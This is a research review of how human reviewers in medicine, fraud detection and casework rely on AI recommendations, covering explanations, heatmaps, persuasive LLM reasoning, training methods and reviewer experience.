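With the biased model, the heatmap's estimated benefit was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a benefit at the top of that range would undo less than two-thirds of the harm.

The heatmaps did contain evidence of the fault. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmap highlighted the patient's bones, whose density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have.

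According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased. Someone who doesn't expect such bias may take a highlighted collarbone for a detail they overlooked or a quirk of the software. A heatmap also shows only which part of the image influenced the model. The clinician has to work out what information the model could have used there, and whether it is relevant to pneumonia.

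Heatmaps may add little even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. The 0.8-point gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant.

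### Written reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (*npj Digital Medicine*, April). They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

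| Form of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The group with step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than the group with only a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians recognise GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis, but they followed more of the correct ones (91% to 94%, compared with 81% to 90%). Written reasoning seems to have reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance.

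The groups also received different advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step gave it one more correct answer in 20, which could explain a good part of the radiologists' gain. To remove this advantage, the researchers first adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, and step-by-step reasoning still did better (p = 0.016). When they instead kept only the cases where all three forms were equally right or equally wrong, it had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues note that this second comparison excludes the cases where the AI's help mattered most. A cleaner experiment would generate the diagnosis and the reasoning once, then hide the reasoning from half the radiologists.

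An argument might still help where an attribution list did not. It can link a finding to a diagnosis step by step, so the radiologist can look for the finding on the scan and judge whether the next step follows. A fraud analyst who sees "new account" and "distant address" in red has to make that connection unaided. The language model's argument may also include a fact about a rare disease that the radiologist has forgotten, whereas the fraud lists only repeated facts from the file. But the experiments differed too much to show that prose is better than a list. The fraud analysts saw only payments that were difficult for their model, while the radiologists' cases ranged from easy to hard.

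### Good arguments for wrong answers

The radiologists read reasoning for a wrong diagnosis only in the four cases that GPT-4 got wrong. The researchers planted no errors and did not vary how persuasive the reasoning was, so the study can't show how a very persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis would affect radiologists.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) deliberately varied how persuasive the explanations were, though its 320 participants were members of the public. They judged whether people earned above a certain income or whether students would pass a course. They saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Participants learned the right answer after every decision.

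Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive texts may also have made it harder for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Earlier work that Marusich and colleagues cite found that deliberately misleading explanations can be more persuasive than accurate ones.

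In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered a question, read a language model's analysis and could then change their answer. The analysis did more good than harm with every model tested. However, with all but one of the models, it also led some people to change a right answer to a wrong one.

These results fit an account in which a fluent argument makes people more willing to agree, whether or not the advice is good. Overall accuracy can then rise because the model is usually right, as with the tie-breakers in *Beyond AI advice*, even if reviewers catch no more of its errors. To find out whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers need to include enough wrong recommendations for a reliable answer and report decisions on them separately.

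### What makes an explanation checkable

An explanation can expose an error only if the reviewer can check whether the explanation is true. A fraud analyst can check little in "Unusual activity on this card", but can compare "Three purchases between 14:02 and 14:40, sent to two addresses" with the payment history. If the claim is true, the analyst can ask whether the pattern suggests fraud, and might find that the customer was buying school uniforms for two households.

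By this standard, the prose about a "sudden spike in inflows" is easier to read than the variable name it replaced but not yet easy to check. It would be better with the two amounts and the dates they cover. Analysts told the system's developers that the prose helped them form a first impression faster. They may be right, but the fraud analysts' confidence in their explanations is a reason not to rely on such reports. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that prose versions of SHAP results did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks about energy forecasts, although the study used language models in place of human readers.

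A written explanation can also misstate how a model reached its prediction. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examines a fluent paragraph about one loan applicant, written by a language model that had been given the credit model's attribution figures. The paragraph said the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a business venture had raised the predicted risk, when all three had lowered it. It correctly described the effect of renting a home but left out the size of the loan, which had raised the risk. A loan officer could confirm every fact about the applicant from the file and still not know that the explanation had reversed the effects of three factors.

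Software is better able than the reviewer to catch that kind of mistake, because it can compare each sentence with the attribution figures before anyone reads it. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) describes a system for fraud analysts that includes such a check. An explanation can pass even when the model is wrong, because the check only tests whether the explanation matches the model. The heatmap of the 80-year-old's bones, for example, matched a model that was wrong about the patient.

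The reviewer therefore needs the case file as well as the explanation. To save time, Martin and colleagues explored showing analysts only the score and the six listed facts. In their simulations, this reduced accuracy only slightly with SHAP or TreeInterpreter, but it would leave analysts with nothing to check the list against. The analysts' own requests in the Amarasinghe interviews were more useful. They wanted information on how the highlighted facts had related to past decisions, and a screen that used the explanation to direct them to the relevant data. Each item on the list could link to the record it came from.

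An explanation could also include the evidence against the model's answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes explanations that link the evidence to the model's verdict from those that link it to the model's uncertainty. For the invented purchase, the second kind might include the facts that the email address matched the cardholder's name but the delivery address was far away, and that the model could not distinguish a thief from someone sending a present. The analyst would then know to look for earlier deliveries to the same address.

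Reviewers may not follow the links. Romeo and Conti found that people are less complacent about wrong recommendations when they put more effort into verifying them. They suggest designing explanations to encourage that effort. For example, a system could ask the analyst to open the record behind the most influential fact before accepting a high score. This would add seconds to every such case, so an organisation should first test whether it leads analysts to reject more of the wrong scores or just to click through the records faster.

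## Does training make reviewers better at using the model?

In the experiment with biased models and heatmaps, about two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that a model could be systematically biased. Training seems the obvious remedy, but the word covers anything from a four-minute text about ChatGPT to two days of supervised practice. For a caseworker who checks benefit claims, the main kinds would look like this:

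| Kind of training | What the caseworker might learn |
|---|---|
| General AI literacy | How models learn from past data, and why a confident answer can be wrong |
| Instruction about this model | The score uses the claimant's past claims but not the documents sent in yesterday |
| Practice on the model's errors | How to decide old cases with known outcomes, some of which the model got wrong, with feedback after each |
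| Training in the underlying task | How to recognise a forged tenancy agreement without any score |

Real courses often combine these, so it's hard to tell which part helped. Some of the best-known studies also trained every participant, so they can't show what the training achieved.

### Two trials of trained physicians

Two trials in Pakistan recruited only physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge a model's answers critically, so it was mostly general AI literacy.

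*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. One group's recommendations were free of errors, while the researchers had planted errors in three of the other group's six. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group with error-free recommendations and 73.3% in the other, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

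The damage on the affected cases was probably about twice the average across all six cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it must have averaged about 62% on the other three.

Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice. But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much harm the course prevented, if any. It also had no group without AI, which makes it harder to tell how much of the score gap came from over-reliance, because a physician who spots a planted error and ignores it still has to solve the case alone and may score lower than a colleague who had good advice.

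The companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested how much access to the model helps trained physicians. All 60 participants took the training before the researchers randomly gave half of them access, and 58 finished the trial. Those with access averaged 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

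The trial tested access to the model rather than the training course. To test the course, the researchers would have had to give the model to both trained and untrained physicians and compare them. The result therefore does not establish "the critical need for AI education" that the trial's abstract says it underscores, though that need may be real. LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial, likewise describes training in evaluating AI output as essential.

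The 2024 American trial of GPT-4, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues), offers a rough comparison. Physicians who used the model scored two points higher than unaided physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model alone scored 16 points higher, so the assisted physicians gained about an eighth of what it could have added. The Lahore physicians gained about 70% (27.5 points out of 39).

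Training might explain some of that contrast, but the trials differed in other ways. Without the model, the American physicians scored 74% and those in Pakistan scored 43%, and people who find a case hard have more reason to take advice. The trials also used different cases and different versions of the model.

LUMS reports that physicians in the companion trial did better than the AI in 31% of cases, and that these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seems to have missed. Course designers could use cases like these to show trainees where their own judgment is most valuable.

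### Lessons in AI literacy

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) compared people with and without a lesson on ChatGPT. The study randomly assigned 36 final-year school students in Estonia to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text. The longer text, which was the lesson, also explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The students then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, four of them wrong, and chose whether to use each answer.

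| | Longer text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that students followed | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers that students rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Correct choices to follow or reject, with half the answers wrong | 57.2% | 62.5% |
| The same, if one answer in ten were wrong | 62.0% | 77.2% |

The bottom row applies the students' error rates to a better model. The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT in general, and suspicion does more harm when most of the advice is right. Cognitive forcing seems to have had a similar effect in the experiment about meals.

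The increase in under-reliance was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the paper's title overstates the result for over-reliance. With so few students, the published averages and spreads are compatible with anything from a 27-point reduction in over-reliance to a 13-point increase. The lesson was also very short, with students spending an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the introduction. Afterwards, those who had read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but hardly better informed about its limitations.

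Brevity can't be the whole explanation. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. The participants in that experiment were university students, and Puppart and Aru point out that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments.

Telling people to be sceptical looks less promising. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau gave people advice on classifying images and made the advice worse as the experiment went on. Calling for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to harm it, according to TRR 318, the Paderborn University research centre that ran the project. This is discouraging because scepticism should help when a model is getting worse.

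A longer lesson with practice had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop taught them how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. They then worked in small groups, predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, trying it, judging the answer and revising the prompt.

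Two days later, both groups used a chatbot to solve science problems. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, but half the prompts left out important information and tended to produce poor answers. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these weak prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final answers were modestly better.

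The workshop pupils accepted nearly as many of the good prompts as the others (74.4% against 79.2%), so they showed no clear sign of the indiscriminate suspicion that appeared in Estonia. The study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the school's timetable decided which classes attended. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test. If the less diligent pupils were more likely to be absent, the workshop would look more effective than it was.

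Trainees' self-assessments are a poor way to evaluate such courses. In the French study, pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then worked through a diagnostic case before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups said it had influenced them more than the remaining students did, but they did not seem able to tell whether the influence had been good or bad. The study had no comparison group without the lecture, so the lecture's effect is unknown.

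Surveys of people's existing knowledge are no clearer. Puppart and Aru cite a study in which clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment an AI favoured as those who were "extremely familiar" with it. But *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review of research on trust, concludes that people with moderate knowledge have the best-calibrated trust and that very experienced users may rely on AI too much. People who choose to learn about AI differ from those who don't, so neither pattern shows what would happen if an organisation trained its reviewers.

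### What this model knows and what it lacks

Training is more useful when it tells caseworkers where a model is unreliable, such as with self-employed claimants, than when it tells them only that models sometimes fail. Chiang and Yin's 2021 experiment, which Puppart and Aru also describe, supports giving specific warnings. People who read a short text warning that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar kinds of data followed fewer of its wrong recommendations.

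Colorado child-protection workers were trained with two worked examples. Grimon and Mills explain that state law determined the decision in both, whatever the model's score. One report clearly alleged sexual abuse of a child with no history, so the law required an investigation. The other concerned a child with a long history, but the new report did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

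These examples are well chosen. Both follow from the fact that the model does not use the new allegation, and a worker who understands this can apply it to families unlike those in the examples. Together they show that scores can be misleadingly low or misleadingly high, so workers are less likely to conclude that the model exaggerates risk. In each case, workers can also check the right answer against the law instead of relying on the trainer.

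They are also extreme examples, and most reports are less clear-cut. The workers did not receive an explanation of why a particular child's score was high or low. The trial also did not test the preparation, because the county prepared its workers beforehand and the same teams then decided cases with and without a score. The fall in injuries is the effect of showing scores to prepared workers, and nobody knows how they would have done without the preparation.

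Knowing what information a model uses is not always enough to use its output well. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray, but they still double-counted the evidence they shared with it. A worker who learns that a score leaves out the allegation knows what to read, whereas a radiologist who learns that an AI saw the same X-ray still has to work out how much less weight to give its opinion.

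Written instruction also works only if people read it, and some of the Douglas County workers had not. A short exercise during a team meeting might have reached more of them and corrected the apparent belief that a score of 8 out of 20 meant a nearly even chance.

### Practising on the model's mistakes

The clearest experiments on training used a simulated spacecraft. In the 2000s, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology asked engineering students to monitor its life-support system with help from an automated aid. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs.

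In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared warning people about an aid's failures with also letting them experience some. They recruited 24 students and excluded one. The students first learned to find faults without the aid in one session. When they learned to use the aid, the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid then missed two of the ten faults in the practice session, and the experimenter told these students how well they had detected the faults. The aid worked perfectly for the others.

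During the 100-minute test that followed, the aid worked properly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80% failed to react before the spacecraft reached a critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in practice. At the second missed fault, the rates were nearly the same (22% and 18%). The students who had only been warned seem to have learned from one real failure what the warning had not taught them.

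At the end of the test, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who had practised with faults the aid missed did no better than the rest. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, practice with false diagnoses made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them more watchful when the aid was silent.

People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. A fraud team that practises only on honest claims with high scores may get better at clearing people but remain just as likely to miss fraud in claims with low scores. To improve at both, it would also need to practise on fraudulent claims with low scores.

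A larger experiment shows that seeing one false diagnosis can also make people less likely to follow a later one. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) used the same kind of simulation with 88 students and again warned everyone to cross-check. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong, and it then gave 5 to 20 correct diagnoses before making another mistake. Two of the 44 students who saw the early mistake followed the final false diagnosis (4.5%), compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4%).

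Among students who worked the full two hours, those who had seen an early failure of the aid later checked 97.4% of the information needed to verify each correct diagnosis, while the rest checked 92.0%. The first group's trust in the aid fell after the failure and slowly recovered, but their checking stayed at the higher level.

More checking would not have prevented every mistake. Of the 11 students who followed the final false diagnosis, five had looked at all the information that contradicted it, but four of those five seemed not to have properly taken it in. Such people would look careful in a log of which files reviewers opened, so practice has to test whether they noticed the contradiction.

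These results seem to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, which concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". If "prevented" means eliminated, there is no conflict, because a few people in the spacecraft experiments made the error whatever their experience. But cutting it from nine people in 44 to two would still be worthwhile. The stronger objection is that the simulation gave unusually good feedback, because the alarm stayed red if a student ordered the wrong repair. A caseworker who wrongly pays a fraudulent claim may never find out, and so can't learn from live work in the same way.

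### Finding the mistakes worth teaching

Researchers can control when a spacecraft simulator fails, but with a real model, someone has to find out where it goes wrong and turn the pattern into something people can remember. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) used software to choose a small set of examples representing the model's strengths and weaknesses. Online workers answered each example, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and saw what similar questions had in common. They then wrote themselves a lesson about when to trust the AI.

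About half the workers correctly identified the kind of question the AI got wrong, and they performed better afterwards. They may already have been better at the task, so the teaching may not fully explain their advantage. The other half saw the same examples but didn't find the pattern, which suggests that trainers should check the lesson each person writes down or state the pattern themselves.

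Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, took the second approach. Their software searches past cases for groups in which people should use the AI more, or less, than they do. It then has a language model describe each group in words, and the descriptions become lessons. In simplified form, the software looks for lessons with a large gain:

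gain = errors people make now − errors they would make by following the lesson

Suppose there are 200 past images of foggy roads. People are right about 70% of them, the AI is right about 90%, and people take the AI's answer half the time, regardless of whether it is right. They make 40 errors. If a lesson taught them to always take the AI's answer on foggy roads, they would make 20, so the lesson has a gain of 20. A lesson to do what people already do has a gain of zero, even if it is correct. The software also rejects groups of images that are too small to matter or for which the lesson would too often be wrong.

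The onboarding method improved accuracy by 5.2% when people had to spot traffic lights in unclear images, compared with people who had no onboarding. It had no effect on accuracy in multiple-choice questions covering many subjects. Showing people the software's advice on when to use the AI, without teaching them first, made them less accurate on those questions. Reviewers can use a lesson only if they can recognise the cases it applies to, which may explain the difference. Fog is visible in an image, but a question that a language model will get wrong may look much like one it will get right.

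To copy this method, an organisation needs the model's error rate, past cases with known answers, records of what people decided without the score, and data on how often they followed the model when they had the score. Cases that people decided before seeing the score could provide some of this.

### Knowing the job itself

A reviewer who rejects a wrong recommendation still has to find the right answer. In the Estonian experiment, students rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers 69 times but solved the puzzle correctly in only 22 of those cases, or about 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four remaining options. Better AI literacy would not have helped much in the other 47 cases, because those students needed to be better at maths.

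Rejecting the model's answer settles the decision only when there are two options, as for a caseworker who can either pay or refuse a claim. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis of pneumonia has many other diseases to choose from, and a child-protection worker who rejects a low score still has to decide how urgently to visit.

Skill at the underlying task may also help people notice errors. Students in both spacecraft experiments learned to diagnose faults by hand, but only Reichenbach and colleagues required theirs to pass a 45-minute test before taking part. Of their students with no experience of failure, 20% followed the false diagnosis, compared with 74% in Bahner and colleagues' study. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as the version of the simulation and the faults the students had already met, so the test may not be the reason.

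Reviewers can find it hard to learn the task from the model. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tested tutorials that used a machine-learning model to teach people to recognise fake reviews. Participants said the tutorials were useful, but they often couldn't see why particular words marked a review as fake or genuine. A model can base its predictions on patterns that mean nothing to a person, and a trainee who memorises those patterns can't tell when they no longer apply.

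No study in this report randomly assigned professionals to training in their own job and then measured how well they used a model. But De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that Allegheny County's hotline staff coped with faulty scores partly because they had learned to assess families before any score existed. Years of professional experience may or may not offer the same protection.

### Teaching a way of working

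Some organisations teach staff a procedure for using AI, or an attitude towards it. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) tested both with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. The researchers work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot, the AI tool the employees used.

Employees first worked in pairs to write a one-page plan for adopting AI. Half the pairs could use Copilot however they liked. The others had to meet by video, talk through the plan and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. The pairs with the fixed procedure averaged 10.7 out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the other pairs, and 27% of them produced no document, compared with 4% of the other pairs. More than a third of the pairs whose working methods the researchers could classify had been unable to meet as instructed.

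The pairs who had followed the procedure then learned to treat AI as a "thought partner", while the others had an ordinary lesson on Copilot's features. Employees then wrote a second document alone. The "thought partner" group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the others 17.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Full marks were more common in the "thought partner" group (77% versus 62%), but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing how many people had reached the maximum, and 55% of that group had not handed in a document.

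All the employees with the fixed procedure and the "thought partner" training took part in the afternoon, and all the others in the morning, so tiredness may account for some of the results. The AI that graded the documents also tended to favour longer ones. Most importantly for reviewers, the employees wrote documents and never had to accept or reject a recommendation that might be wrong, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of training affects over-reliance. It is still a useful warning to an office that plans to impose a new review procedure. Staff should rehearse the procedure on ordinary cases, with the usual software and time limits, before it becomes compulsory.

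### What a training session should contain

Practice with feedback on the model's own errors is the best-supported kind of training. It reduced mistakes in two randomised experiments with the spacecraft simulator. In a 2023 study by Mozannar and colleagues, onboarding based on a model's strengths and weaknesses helped with one of two tasks. But the participants in these experiments were students and members of the public, not working reviewers. Telling people what a model leaves out could plausibly help too, but there is less evidence for it, and the results for general AI literacy conflict.

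The studies that compared trained and untrained people tested them soon after the training. The longest gap was two days, between the French pupils' workshop and their test. The spacecraft students were tested on the same day as their experience of failure, and the Estonian students went straight from the text to the puzzles. The Colorado trial lasted 17 months, but it had no unprepared workers for comparison.

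For a fraud team, a training session based on this evidence could begin with a few old cases shown without scores. Reviewers who struggle with these cases need training in fraud work first. The trainer would then explain what the score predicts, what probability each score level represents and which information the model never receives. Next, the trainer would work through two examples in the Colorado style, perhaps an honest claimant whose history produces a high score and a new claimant with forged documents and a low score.

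Reviewers would spend most of the session practicing on past cases with known outcomes. They would see the score, decide, and immediately learn the right answer. If the model is right 95% of the time, 40 randomly chosen cases would contain only about two of its errors, so the trainer might include 12, with some scores that were too high and some that were too low. The trainer should also include cases where the model was right and reviewers tend to override it, and should tell everyone that errors are much rarer in live work. Otherwise reviewers could become generally suspicious of the model, which is what made the Estonian students reject good answers.

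After every few cases, reviewers would write down when they would follow the model and when they would doubt it, and the trainer would correct anything that didn't match the evidence. The trainer would then test reviewers on new cases to see whether the lessons had worked. The trainer should count wrong recommendations followed separately from right ones rejected, because in a combined count, fewer errors of the first kind can hide more of the second.

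If the organisation can't train everyone at once, it can choose at random who goes first and give both groups the same test cases. Testing both groups again a month later, before the second group is trained, would provide evidence missing from all of these studies. Training also need not be the only safeguard. All 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* had training in AI, and a change to the screen still improved their reasoning.

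The practice cases will also go out of date. When developers retrain the model, it may stop making its old mistakes and start making new ones, and reviewers who learned the old pattern could doubt the model where it is now right.

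## Are experienced reviewers safer, and do their skills last?

Experienced reviewers do seem better at noticing when a model's output is wrong, but an organisation that gives the output only to its most experienced staff can't depend on them to catch the errors. Researchers can't randomly assign experience, so the evidence comes from comparing senior and junior professionals, who may also differ in age, confidence and the work they usually do.

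### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and put each into a standard category for how suspicious it looked. A simulated AI suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

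| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still misjudged over half the mammograms.

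A manager could easily miss this difference in routine accuracy figures. At the rates in the table, if the AI were wrong on 5% of cases, inexperienced readers would get 76.7% right overall and very experienced readers would get 80.5%, a gap of about four percentage points. If the AI were wrong on 30% of cases, as in the last 40 mammograms, the gap would be nearly ten points.

The drops are measured from performance with right advice, not from unaided reading, so they include any help the right suggestions gave as well as the harm from the wrong ones. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than they should be with a system fit for clinical use.

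A later eye-tracking study suggests that expertise offers incomplete protection partly because readers may not examine a cancer closely enough to apply their expertise when the AI misses it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers looked less at cancers the AI missed, and their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%.

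### Smaller studies with different results

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an estimated cancer risk. About half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. The ten trainees in their first three years chose the correct next step 77.3% of the time when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The ten advanced trainees, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did so 90.7% and 89.3% of the time, respectively.

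The result for juniors agrees with Dratsch and colleagues, but the result for seniors does not. The seniors here were advanced trainees, yet they resisted wrong advice far better than the fully qualified radiologists in Dratsch's study. The task probably explains much of the difference. The cases were written reports in which someone had already found and described the abnormality, so a wrong estimate contradicted the report. The wrong estimates were also usually far off, by a median of 41 percentage points. The trainees also had to rate their confidence in every estimate, which may have made them more critical.

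*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study with nine readers, also found that very experienced readers resisted false alarms on real images. When the AI falsely flagged brain aneurysms, the number of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 19 of 30 to 7. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable with or without the AI. An expert can check the spot a false alarm marks and dismiss it, but gets no such prompt when the AI misses a cancer.

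A study of autism diagnosis suggests the same, but from very few decisions. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to decide from children's records whether to refer them for an autism evaluation. Software underlined relevant behaviours in half the cases and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees got none of their four decisions right, while fully trained clinicians got four of six right.

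If training made no difference, there would still be about a 7% chance that all four correct answers came from the trained group. Six of the ten decisions also concerned a child whose notes, because of an editing mistake, still stated that the child had autism. When the software was right, trained clinicians made the correct decision 9 times out of 16 and trainees 11 times out of 16. Leroy and colleagues suggest that experienced clinicians may be too sceptical of good advice, but a difference of two decisions is too small to establish that.

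The largest of these studies can't test resistance to wrong advice, because its AI was always right. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 231 emergency physicians 20 chest X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung). The physicians first gave their own view, then saw the AI's marking and said whether they would order a CT scan. The researchers counted a pneumothorax as caught if a physician spotted it at first or said they would order a scan after seeing the marking.

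On subtle cases, the catch rate rose by about 30 points for general practitioners, trainees and specialists alike. Correct advice had brought the groups level in the mammography experiment, but here general practitioners finished at 79.7% and specialists at 92.1%. This measure could only rise, because a scan could add a catch but nothing could remove one. Some answers also contradicted each other, such as reporting a pneumothorax and then saying the AI's marking was a reason to drop the scan. Excluding these pairs of answers, 30% of the total, cut the overall rise in scan orders from 18.6 points to 5.1.

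### Why juniors can gain most and lose most

A simple model shows how this happens. Let *u* be a reviewer's unaided accuracy, and *s* the chance that they adopt the model's answer when it differs from their own. For a yes/no decision:

accuracy with right advice = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *s*

accuracy with wrong advice = *u* × (1 − *s*)

Suppose a junior reviewer is right 60% of the time and adopts the AI's answer in 60% of the cases where they disagree. Right advice would raise the junior's accuracy by 24 points to 84%, and wrong advice would lower it by 36 points to 24%. For a senior reviewer who is right 85% of the time and adopts 30% of conflicting answers, right advice would raise accuracy by 4.5 points to 89.5%, and wrong advice would lower it by 25.5 points to 59.5%.

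The junior gains more partly because there are more mistakes to correct. But the junior's larger loss comes entirely from switching more readily, so expertise protects a reviewer only if the reviewer is also willing to disagree with the advice. If the senior switched as often as the junior, the senior would lose 51 points when the advice was wrong, because someone who is usually right has more right answers to give up.

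It can still make sense for juniors to defer to a model that is much more accurate than they are. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found that juniors noticed some wrong estimates. Their median trust was 4 out of 5 for right estimates and 3 for wrong ones, compared with 5 and 1 among advanced trainees. But even when trainees put a case in the right category despite a wrong estimate, they still followed that estimate 19.4% of the time when choosing what to do next.

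Studies of live colonoscopies, in which software marks possible growths on the video, also suggest that less experienced doctors often gain more. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors who perform colonoscopies. With the software, the seven less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of examinations, up from 31.9%. The six experienced doctors' rate went from 28.3% to 26.7%, which was not a significant change. A 2024 randomised trial, *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, found a similar pattern, but the differences could easily have been due to chance.

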